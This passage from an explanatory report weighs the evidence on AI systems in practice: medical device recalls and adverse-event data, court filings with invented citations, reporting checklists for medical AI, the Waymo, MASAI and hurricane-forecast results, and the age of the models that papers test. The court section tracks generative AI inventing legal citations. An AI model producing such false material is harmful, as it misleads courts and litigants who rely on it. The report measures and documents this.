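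AI-enabled medical devices can be recalled for faults that have nothing to do with AI. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) lists recalls for low battery life and a faulty locking mechanism. Three-quarters of the 113 recalls in that study involved software, but these included scans that were lost or went to several patients, which need not involve an AI model. It is plausible that missing clinical studies lead to recalls, but the evidence doesn't yet show this.

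### Adverse-event reports

The FDA also collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions in a database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports. Most were about a machine that identifies microbes and an app that measures blood sugar.

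These two products aren't necessarily the most dangerous. They may have many more users than the others, or their makers may be more careful about reporting problems. MAUDE doesn't record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it:

failure rate = number of failures / number of uses

A device with 100 reports from a million uses is much safer than one with ten reports from 1,000 uses, but it looks ten times worse in the database.

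The reports are often incomplete. None of the 943 included the location of the event, and 73% didn't record whether the person reporting it was a health professional. Two reports listed a death, but the details indicated that the device had not caused either death.

Babic and colleagues point out that the reporting categories were designed for devices such as hip implants, and some AI failures don't fit them. If a model is less accurate for one group of patients, the device hasn't broken down in the usual sense. A doctor who relies on a false negative may never learn that the patient was ill and so have nothing to report. A device with no reports could be very safe, rarely used or wrong in ways that nobody notices.

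### Invented citations in court

AI failures are more visible in court filings, because a judge or opponent can look up a citation and find that the case doesn't exist. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database started in April 2025, lists court decisions in cases where generative AI produced false material, usually invented citations. The latest total is 2,334 cases, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

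The number of cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November, Charlotin had logged 117 for the fourth quarter. He largely credits better AI tools for the decline and doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

That view is reasonable if lawyers and litigants now use AI in a very large number of filings. The 2,334 cases would be about one in 430 filings if they had used it in one million, and about one in 43,000 if they had used it in 100 million. Nobody has counted the filings, so we can't tell from the database which rate is closer.

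AI use has probably grown while the number of cases has fallen, so the risk per filing has probably fallen even faster. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. But most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, and the survey didn't cover them.

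A UK collection has the same limitation. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Matthew Lee, 2026) provisionally classes 64 of its 100 entries as involving people or companies without a lawyer, and 18 as involving lawyers. This doesn't show that lawyers use AI more carefully, because nobody knows how many people in each group used it. In some entries, AI use is only suspected.

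Both collections depend on somebody noticing the error and a court mentioning it, so they are likely to miss many subtler mistakes, such as citing a real case that doesn't support the argument. Part of the recent decline could reflect a shift toward errors that are harder to spot.

Research on scientific papers shows how to get a better count of invented citations. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 invented citations appeared in 2025. Journals and preprint sites had caught only a fraction of them. Because the total number of references is known, researchers can also calculate the rate of invented citations and compare it with the rate before language models became common. A court could estimate its own rate by checking every citation in a random sample of its filings.

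### Comparing AI with people

People who favor faster adoption can fairly object that humans fail too, so AI should be judged against the current rate of harm rather than against zero. Kalra and Paddock note that about 32,000 people died in US road crashes each year and that human error caused more than 90% of crashes. If driverless cars cut deaths to 25,000 a year, banning them until they were perfect would mean 7,000 more deaths each year than allowing them.

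But meeting that standard may take more evidence than a clean test provides. Showing 20% fewer deaths than human drivers takes 11 billion miles, 40 times the distance in the 275-million-mile test. Regulators who expect the cars to be safer could reduce the distance by requiring evidence only that they are at most slightly more dangerous than human drivers. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, allowing a death rate up to 20% above the human one would cut the distance to about 2.8 billion miles, assuming the cars are really 20% safer. Regulators can also allow a small number of cars at first and add more as evidence builds up. Driverless taxis have since driven far enough for useful comparisons with human drivers on less serious crashes.

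In many jobs, nobody has measured the human error rate well. Lawyers cited cases wrongly long before ChatGPT, but Charlotin's database includes only errors made with AI, so it can't show whether filings are now more or less reliable overall. A fair comparison would check filings from before and after ChatGPT in the same way.

Similar error rates can lead to different patterns of harm. A radiologist who tends to miss one kind of bleed affects only their own patients, while a model with the same weakness may repeat it in hundreds of hospitals. But the company can correct the model everywhere at once, which is much harder to do with radiologists. Total harm can also fall while one group becomes less safe, for example if driverless cars prevented many drunk-driving deaths but hit more cyclists.

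A hospital considering the brain-scan system should therefore compare how many bleeds its radiologists miss with and without it, and check the results separately for the patients most at risk. If the system halves the number of missed bleeds without making any group worse off, the hospital has a strong reason to use it, even though it still misses some.

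## What reporting checklists fix and what they leave

Many of the problems described so far are hard to spot because papers leave out facts that readers need. A paper on brain scans may not mention the type of scanner, and a paper on sepsis may not explain which predictions the researchers counted. A reporting checklist lists what authors should disclose in a given kind of paper. Medical AI now has more than two dozen checklists, but only 12% of the models that Otokiti and colleagues reviewed followed an established reporting or development standard.

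### Disclosing a weakness and judging it

TRIPOD+AI is the main checklist for models that predict a diagnosis or a patient's future course. Collins, Moons and colleagues started with 65 candidate items and asked specialists to rate them in two surveys, the second of which drew 200 responses. The final version has 27 items, some with several parts (*TRIPOD+AI statement*, 2024).

A team can comply with every item on the checklist and still do a poor study. For example, researchers who never wrote a study protocol comply by saying so. Collins and colleagues stress that the checklist is "not a quality appraisal tool".

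Readers who want to judge a study's quality need a risk-of-bias tool, such as *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025). It has 16 questions about how researchers built a model and 18 about how they tested it. For the two that deal directly with data leakage, the assessor checks whether the model's inputs would be available at the time of use and whether there is evidence that the researchers prevented leakage when they split their data. The assessor also rates how well the study matches the intended use, because a test on adults may have a low risk of bias but be of little use to a children's hospital.

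Studies that disclose too little are hard to judge. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* (2026), a review of models for a dangerous condition in pregnancy, used the older version of PROBAST partly because the reviewers expected a full PROBAST+AI assessment to record mostly missing information rather than actual bias.

### Checklists for each stage of evidence

| Name | What it covers |
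|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Studies that build or test a prediction model |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Studies that develop, adapt or evaluate a large language model for health care |
| STARD-AI | Studies of how accurately an AI system makes a diagnosis |
| DECIDE-AI | Early use by clinicians with real patients |
| SPIRIT-AI | Plans for clinical trials |
| CONSORT-AI | Results of clinical trials |
| REFORMS | Research that uses machine learning, in any science |
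| PROBAST+AI | Judging bias and relevance in studies of prediction models |

Several of these lists include items directly relevant to readiness. Under TRIPOD+AI, authors should describe the setting, the intended users, the expertise those users need, and how to handle poor or missing input when the model is in use. But the items on user expertise and poor input apply only to papers that develop a model. A team that tests someone else's model at a new hospital can skip both, although it may be the first to learn how often laboratory results arrive late.

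STARD-AI covers where the data came from and who labeled them, according to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* (2026). DECIDE-AI suits products that change while people are using them. *Beyond Time Saved* (2026), a review of software that drafts doctors' notes, borrowed items from DECIDE-AI because such software fits into clinicians' work and needs safety monitoring. Under CONSORT-AI, authors report any analysis of the system's errors and how they identified those errors, or justify not doing an analysis.

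### One paper before and after a checklist

Suppose a team submits a paper on a model that predicts which hospital patients will need intensive care within 24 hours. The paper reports an AUROC of 0.90 on records from the team's own hospital and concludes that the model could help doctors act sooner. The journal then requires the team to follow the TRIPOD+AI reporting checklist.

| What the team must disclose | What readers learn | What stays the same |
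|---|---|---|
| Setting and number of hospitals | All the data came from surgical wards at one university hospital | Nobody has tested the model elsewhere |
| How and when staff recorded each input | One input is a request for an intensive care bed | The 0.90 still depends on that input |
| Number of outcomes, with a confidence interval | Only 42 of 600 test patients needed intensive care, so the interval runs from 0.84 to 0.96 | The test is still small |
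| Handling of missing or poor data | The team has no plan for late laboratory results | The model may fail when results are late |
| Expertise that users need | The team assumed that nurses would need no training | No nurse has tried the model |

The confidence interval comes from a standard approximation:

standard error = √{[A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (m × n)}

Here A is the AUROC, m is the number of patients who needed intensive care and n is the number who didn't. Q₁ is A/(2 − A), and Q₂ is 2A²/(1 + A). With m = 42 and n = 558, the standard error is 0.032, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of 0.90.

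The most serious finding is that the model uses the bed request as an input. Doctors request a bed after deciding that a patient needs one, and the model is supposed to warn them before that. An assessor using PROBAST+AI would have good reason to rate the study at high risk of bias. But neither tool can show what the AUROC would be without the bed request. To find out, somebody has to remove it, retrain the model and test it again.

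Some problems could stay hidden even in a fully compliant paper. Authors must state whether their code is available, but they don't have to share it, so readers might never find a programming mistake. Authors must also name and justify their performance measures, but they can choose the AUROC alone, so a hospital couldn't tell how many alarms would be false. Readers also wouldn't learn about other teams that had tried the same idea, failed and published nothing.

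### What authors leave out

Recent audits have found large gaps in reporting. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* (2026) covered 53 studies of models that predict outcomes for COVID-19 patients. The 22 machine learning studies reported 28% of checklist items on average, compared with 38% for the 31 that used conventional statistics. The comparison is a little unfair to the machine learning studies, because the reviewers scored them against TRIPOD+AI, which is longer than the original TRIPOD and was probably published after many of them.

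Two smaller audits found higher averages. *Machine learning and deep learning for predicting acute exacerbation* (2026) found an average of 54% across 13 studies that predicted flare-ups of a chronic lung disease. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* (2025), a review of cancer research, found an average of 60% across 28 studies. These averages are only roughly comparable because auditors don't all score papers the same way. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) offers a common scoring method.

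An average can also hide the omissions that matter most to a hospital. All 28 cancer studies stated their objectives and described their participants, but on average only 23% reported the items on poor data and user involvement. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (2026) examined 75 studies of intensive care patients with sepsis. An AUROC was available from 64, but only 38 reported calibration, which shows whether about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. Only three reported a prospective evaluation.

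Randomized trials have similar gaps. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* checked 74 reports against the 14 AI items in CONSORT-AI.

| What authors should report | Share that reported it fully |
|---|---|
| How the AI fitted into the trial site, including equipment | 28% |
| Which version of the AI they used | 23% |
| How people handled the input, and what expertise they needed | 34% |
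| How the AI's output affected decisions or care | 51% |
| Whether and how others can get access to the AI or its code | 42% |

All 23 reports on tools for clinicians explained how the output affected decisions, but only 6 of the 38 on tools for patients or the public did. This difference is worrying because people without medical training are more likely to need instructions for interpreting an answer.

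The scoring was strict, because an item counted only if the report covered every part of it. With partial credit, the score for how people handled the input rises from 34% to 69%. Some items also fit language models badly. CONSORT-AI was written with conventional AI in mind, where a team can set a minimum image resolution before the trial starts. It is much harder to set a minimum quality for what a patient types into a chatbot.

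These differences may help explain a much better result from an earlier audit. Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, found that 65 trials of AI met a median of 90% of CONSORT-AI's requirements, but often did not report the algorithm's version.

### Whether checklists change research

The best before-and-after evidence concerns the original TRIPOD, published in 2015. Zamanipoor Najafabadi, Ramspek and colleagues (2020), in *TRIPOD statement*, compared 32 papers from the three years before it with 38 from 2016 and 2017, all from seven leading medical journals. The share of TRIPOD items reported rose only from 74% to 76%, and the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 7. Papers that cited TRIPOD reported no more of the items than papers that didn't.

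Research methods improved more than reporting did.

| Practice | Before TRIPOD | After TRIPOD |
|---|---|---|
| Reported calibration | 66% | 87% |
| Developed a model and validated it externally in the same paper | 31% | 39% |
| Used multiple imputation, a recommended way to handle missing data | 38% | 50% |
| Assessed clinical usefulness, for example with decision curves | 6% | 21% |

TRIPOD may have helped improve methods by making good ones better known, but methods might have improved without it. The study has no comparison group, and two years is a short time for a checklist to affect research that takes years to finish.

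Early evidence on TRIPOD+AI is no more encouraging. *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality* (2025) examined 522 abstracts on AI in orthopedic surgery, 214 from before the checklist and 308 from the 18 months after it. None met all four items the researchers checked. The share that gave the numbers of both patients and outcomes rose from 33% to 40%, a difference that chance could explain. The full papers may contain more than their abstracts.

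In the audit of generative AI trials, the nine reports that cited CONSORT-AI covered 64% of the applicable items, compared with 47% for the other 65 reports. The checklist may have reminded authors to include more, or careful authors may be more likely to cite it. Randomly assigning authors to receive a checklist would distinguish between these explanations.

### Silent trials without a standard

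The Adelaide-led review of 75 silent trials shows how inconsistent a type of study can be when it has no agreed guidelines. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes huge variation in how researchers ran the trials and measured success. Some researchers focused on scores that weren't clinically useful. Others reported the bare minimum, with no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting.

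A hospital's report that a model passed a silent trial is hard to interpret, because one hospital may have checked only the AUROC, while another also checked whether data arrived on time and whether the model worked for each group of patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* suggests several things to measure, including delays, missing data and how often the model is run on patients it wasn't designed for.

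*Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) introduced Project CANAIRI, an international collaboration that is now developing guidance on silent trials. McCradden would like hospitals to be required to run a silent trial before adopting an AI tool. This would catch some failures early, but without a minimum standard, hospitals could run the least demanding trial that meets the requirement.

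### VERSIO-AI and tests of language models

In many papers, researchers give an existing language model a set of questions and count the correct answers. Gringras and Salahshoor argue in *Frontier Lag* (2026) that the main medical checklists don't cover this kind of test, because it involves neither a prediction model nor a randomized trial. An audit in which only 18.4% of full papers gave the date of the test prompted them to propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist.

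VERSIO-AI focuses on how the researchers set up the model. The same model can give different results depending on the prompt, whether it can use tools such as web search, whether its reasoning mode is on, and its temperature, a setting that controls how much the answers vary. The audit of generative AI trials cites an experiment with four emergency cases in which GPT-4o's leading diagnosis was right 100% of the time at a temperature of 0 and 89% at 1. A paper that gives only the model's name leaves out information another team would need to repeat the test.

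Gringras and Salahshoor designed VERSIO-AI to work alone or as a short addition to another checklist. It is still a proposal, which they opened for 60 days of public comment. In medicine, the gap in existing checklists is probably smaller than they suggest, since the TRIPOD-LLM checklist covers evaluations of language models and MI-CLEAR-LLM covers studies of their accuracy. VERSIO-AI could be more useful in law, education and coding, which their audit also covered. Like any checklist, it can't show whether a newer model or a better prompt would have changed the result.

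### What law and energy have instead

Neither law nor energy appears to have a reporting checklist as well established as TRIPOD+AI. Researchers in both fields can use REFORMS, whose 32 questions cover data leakage and whether the findings are likely to hold elsewhere, but it has little detail specific to either field.

A reporting checklist for legal AI research would need to include when each document given to the model was written and whether its author already knew the outcome. Those two facts would let readers tell a model that forecasts outcomes from one that sorts finished judgments. Courts have rules on what lawyers file, and some have rules on lawyers' use of AI, but these don't cover how researchers test a legal tool.

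In energy research, shared test sets such as PGLearn and RL2Grid partly serve the purpose of a checklist by giving every team the same problem. Building engineers also have general protocols for measuring energy savings, such as the International Performance Measurement and Verification Protocol. A short checklist for new controllers could build on the review by Khabbazi and colleagues. Authors would state how long the test lasted, how much of the building it covered, whether they measured or simulated the old controller's energy use, and what the installation cost.

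### Too many lists and too little enforcement

Vinay, Jodalli and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, counted 27 guidelines for medical AI published between 2020 and 2025. The count is rough, because it includes PROBAST+AI twice and leaves out papers that aren't free to read. The reviewers also rated the guidelines' quality, but they used a tool designed to assess advice on treating patients. They faulted TRIPOD+AI for not presenting different options for managing a disease, although it isn't meant to do that.

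Defenders of checklists can reply that most researchers need only one or two, since each covers a different kind of study. Choosing the wrong one can't be the main problem, because 46 of the 74 reports on generative AI trials didn't mention following any reporting guideline. The length of the checklists may be a better objection. *Artificial Intelligence in bone Metastases* (2025) points out that one item in the original TRIPOD has 12 parts, and authors must report all of them to get credit. It also notes that nobody has agreed on which items matter most or what score is good enough.

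Authors can also satisfy a checklist item without giving readers the information they need. A team that writes "GPT-4" has loosely named a version, but several models with different abilities have had that name. Even a vague written answer has some value, because it gives reviewers something specific to question. Whether they do depends largely on journals, and only 3 of the 52 journals in the 2024 audit explicitly endorsed or required CONSORT-AI.

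Stricter journal rules might help, but the evidence is weak. Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues found that reporting was no better in journals that required authors to follow TRIPOD. But they checked the journals' rules when they wrote their own paper, so some of the papers they studied may have been published before the rules existed. A requirement also does little if nobody compares the completed checklist with the paper. Gringras and Salahshoor want funders to require disclosure as a condition of grants, which would reach researchers before they run their tests.

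Medical regulators have more power than journals because they can keep a product off the market. Moons and colleagues suggest that regulators use PROBAST+AI when they review software that makes predictions. But regulators don't always ask for strong evidence. Under the FDA's 510(k) process, a company mainly has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *Transforming sepsis management* (2025) cites evaluations in which fewer than 10% of FDA-authorized AI devices had support from prospective trials.

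Companies may give regulators evidence that they never publish, so a missing paper doesn't prove that nobody tested the product. Some AI systems never reach a medical regulator, including much of the software that lawyers and building managers buy. A hospital, law firm or building owner could set its own conditions by refusing to sign a contract until the seller discloses the system's version, test setting and known errors, and lets the buyer test the system on local cases.

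## Results that held up in use, and studies that understate AI

Some AI systems have done as well in use as their test results suggested, or better. Many papers also test models well behind the best available, so their scores can understate what current AI can do. Cutting every published score by the same amount to correct for inflated results would therefore underrate some systems.

### Hurricane forecasts

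Conventional weather models solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. AI weather models learn patterns from past weather. They have existed in some form since about 2022, according to WPLG Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). The US National Hurricane Center began using one from Google DeepMind in its official forecasts in 2025. Meszaros (2026) writes in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that new models usually take years to refine, but that this one was already among the best at predicting storms' paths and strength by the end of its first season.

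Hurricane forecasts are easy to score fairly because forecasters issue them before anyone knows what the storm will do. The usual measure is track error, the distance between the predicted and actual positions of the storm's center. If the official five-day forecasts miss by an average of 200 nautical miles and a model's miss by an average of 140, the model's track error is 30% lower.

DeepMind's model has beaten the official hurricane track forecasts for two seasons in a row. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, compared forecasts through September 6, 2026, using data from a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center. The model predicted storms' paths better than every other publicly available model in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Its track forecasts were up to 30% better than the official ones at five days, and its forecasts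 of storm strength were roughly as good. The official forecast is a strong baseline because the center's forecasters can consult many models, including DeepMind's, before they issue it.

These scores cover only part of the season, and no Atlantic hurricane had formed by then, so the Atlantic results came from weaker storms. The first hurricane, Isaias, arrived in October. Conventional models initially forecast a track toward southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's forecast one toward the western Florida Panhandle from the start. Isaias came ashore there, near Destin, as a Category 2 storm. DeepMind's forecast is consistent with two seasons of averages, though on its own it could have been luck.

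Other AI models may not deserve the same trust. In *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, Lowry reports that the weather technology company HurriLab found wide differences between them.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden's breast screening program. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard method or to screening with AI support. The AI's estimate of each woman's risk determined whether one or two radiologists read her mammogram. The AI also helped them spot suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome after two years of follow-up. The numbers of cancers in the table come from ecancer, a cancer news site.

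| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group had 44% fewer readings to do. The study provides much stronger evidence than a test on old mammograms, because the AI affected real decisions and the researchers then waited to see which women developed cancer.

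Interval cancers, the main outcome, are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. It did show that AI support was no more than 20% worse, which is what the researchers had designed it to do.

Some reports overstated the result of this well-run trial. ecancer presented the difference as a 12% reduction, and Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, wrote of "significant decreases". An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly describes the difference as nonsignificant.

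The increase in sensitivity also needs careful reading. The researchers calculated it as

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Even with the same interval cancer rate as the other group, screening sensitivity in the AI group would still have risen to about 78%. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding extra cancers that, in the other group, hadn't come to light within two years.

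Some of those extra cancers would probably have become dangerous later. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. The European panel thinks a real benefit is more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but some small cancers grow very slowly, so only longer follow-up can show whether finding them helped.

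The measured benefit of AI grew as the trial went on. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which AI support found 1.2 times as many cancers, a difference that just missed statistical significance. In the full trial, the ratio was 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51), so discounting the interim figure would have moved it further from the final one.

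Other studies favor AI support by different amounts. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* covers a Swedish trial in which one radiologist with AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and a Korean study in which AI increased detection by 13.8% when one radiologist read each mammogram. The reviewers calculated an average across these two studies and MASAI but advised against using that average because the three studies addressed different questions.

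*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that AI is already part of breast screening in the Danish Capital Region and in some clinics in Hungary and the United States. Other countries still have reason to run their own tests. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a radiologist in Barcelona, says that the MASAI trial tested one AI system, on one type of machine, with fairly experienced radiologists. The trial also didn't measure long-term outcomes or cost-effectiveness. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that England launched a trial in November 2026 that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

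### Driverless taxis

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
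|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row amounts to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. If the human rate is right, chance could move the 95% figure only to between about 85% and 99%. Waymo has now driven nearly 275 million miles, the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated would have to be driven without a death. However, the last row combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't show how the death rates compare.

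Waymo's advantage has also lasted as its service has grown. Its rate of crashes in which an airbag opened was 71% below the human rate after 71.1 million miles, and 82% below after almost four times that distance.

These percentages depend heavily on the benchmark, the estimated crash rate for human drivers. Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and the miles people drive in the same counties. It keeps only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most. Because people don't report every crash, it also raises the benchmark for injury crashes, using a government estimate that 32% of them never reach the police:

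adjusted rate = reported rate / (1 − 0.32)

Without this step, the human rate would be about 2.56 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74% but not disappear. The other two rows of the table don't use this adjustment.

Waymo acknowledges that there is no perfect comparison. Its benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night, and none of Waymo's cities gets much snow. The human crash rate includes crashes by drunk drivers and people in old cars, which is right for a city deciding whether more Waymo taxis would make its streets safer. But a sober, careful driver in a new car probably has a better record than the average.

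The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' reports of crashes involving self-driving cars from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even minor bumps, so the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes met that standard, including 64 involving Waymo cars with no human driver.

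Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often.

The results varied between cities. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes than with human drivers in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher, but the sample there was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Both San Francisco figures could be right, since IIHS included crashes that damaged only property and studied an earlier period.

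Waymo's injury crash rate is similar in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles, but the benchmark, an estimated rate for human drivers, is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. An error in the San Francisco benchmark could considerably change Waymo's reported advantage there.

Hughes (2026) objects in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that crash data on self-driving cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. IIHS largely agrees. Its researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate records, and they warn that nobody can keep reading reports by hand as fleets grow. Their judgments about which crashes to exclude could have favored Waymo. But people leave about half of all crashes unreported, which makes human drivers look safer than they are.

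Both comparisons rely on mileage figures that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Its competitors don't publish theirs, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates. Waymo's record is strong evidence that its taxis are safer than average human driving where they operate, but it isn't evidence about other companies' cars.

### What the successes have in common

| | Hurricane model | MASAI | Waymo |
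|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Predict a storm's path and strength | Sort mammograms and mark suspicious areas | Drive passengers around certain cities |
| Baseline | Official forecasts and other leading models | Two radiologists | Human drivers in the same areas |
| Outcome | What the storm did | Cancers found over two years | Injuries and opened airbags |
| Conditions | Live forecasts | A national screening program | Public streets |

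In each case, researchers could compare the system with a strong alternative under real conditions, and outsiders can examine the results. Each system also has a fairly narrow job. Even Waymo, which handles difficult city driving, chooses where its taxis operate. Human backup varies among the three, since forecasters and radiologists can overrule the AI but a Waymo taxi has nobody at the wheel.

These three cases can't show that these features make AI succeed, because the cases were chosen for their success. If 97 other systems had the same features and failed, this list would look the same. Adding more successes, such as Sepsis Watch, wouldn't help. To find out whether the features matter, researchers would have to compare the success rates of systems that have them and systems that don't.

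A narrow task, public checks and testing in real use don't guarantee good results. Some AI hurricane models are weaker than DeepMind's, although they do the same job and anyone can check them against the same storms. The 2019 sepsis competition had public rules and a narrow task, yet at a new hospital its entries scored worse than giving no alerts at all. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult compared the tool with usual care in working clinics and found no clear reduction in treatment failures.

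Strong baselines and public outcomes make it much easier to tell whether a system is good. A favorable result from a test that has them therefore deserves more trust than an equally favorable score on old records.

### When papers test yesterday's models

Research on large language models often has the opposite problem. A team may test a model in early 2024, publish in 2025 and find readers citing the paper in 2026 as evidence of what "AI" can do. Gringras and Salahshoor call this the publication elicitation gap, the difference between the AI systems a paper tested and those a reasonable reader today would take it to describe. ("Elicitation" means getting a model to show what it can do.)

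They divide the gap into three parts:

- **Age:** better models were already available when the researchers ran their test.
- **Tier:** the researchers used a cheaper model, such as GPT-4o mini, when its stronger sibling GPT-4o was available.
- **Settings:** the paper doesn't say whether the model could reason at length before answering, search the web or use other tools.

To measure the gap, Gringras and Salahshoor searched for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026. An AI model screened 112,303 candidates and identified 18,574 that tested language models, mainly in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. The researchers then looked up each paper's best model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI maintains.

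The index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. The version in the audit covers about 165 models and sets GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. A score means nothing by itself, but the difference between two scores shows how far apart the models are. Models one major generation apart, such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3 Opus, differ by about 12 points on average. For each paper,

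gap = score of the best model publicly available at the time of the test − score of the best model in the paper

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9. If a team tested only Claude 3.7 Sonnet when Claude Opus 4.5 was the best model available, the gap between the tested model and the best one would be 7.9 points.

The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could score, and it grew by about 4 points a year. The best available models improved by about 12.5 points a year over roughly the same period, so the median paper was about ten months behind them. Researchers moved to better models over time, but the models they used improved only about two-thirds as fast as the best ones.

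The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't say when the test took place. For those papers, Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed the test happened 180 days before publication, but they also tried other assumptions.

| Test date | Median gap |
|---|---|
| Same day as publication, if the paper doesn't say | 14.84 |
| 180 days before publication, if the paper doesn't say | 10.45 |
| 365 days before publication, if the paper doesn't say | 3.83 |
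| Only papers that state the date | 3.52 |

The last figure involves no guessing, and it corresponds to a lag of only three or four months. But it covers just 746 papers, and researchers who record their test dates may also choose models more carefully. The direction of the finding is therefore much more certain than the figure of 10.45.

Vague model names add to the uncertainty. In 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025, the audit lists GPT-3.5 or an older model as the best one tested. Most of those papers identified the model only as "ChatGPT", which the audit counts as a 2023 version of GPT-3.5. When Gringras and Salahshoor instead guessed the version from the date, the median gap for the whole audit fell to 9.01.

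### Claims about "AI" in general

An old result does little harm if readers know which model produced it. But Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI or language models in general (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%). They had an AI model label the abstracts, then corrected for its errors using 231 papers that two people had also labeled. The odds of such a conclusion rose by about 23% with each year of publication.

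The two researchers give the example of a team that tests GPT-4o mini without a reasoning mode, tools or web search, and concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A journalist could then report that AI fails at diagnosis, and a doctor who read only the abstract would have no reason to object. The full paper may not describe the test setup either. Among papers with available full text, only 21% of those that tested a model capable of extended reasoning reported whether that mode was on, and only 5.6% of those that tested a model able to use tools reported whether it had any.

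Outdated models are a problem across this research, including in papers with positive conclusions about AI. In their audit, Gringras and Salahshoor found that papers with negative and positive conclusions did not clearly differ in how outdated their models were, after adjusting for field and year. The audit therefore doesn't support the suspicion that critics get poor results by choosing old models.

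### What the gap can't show

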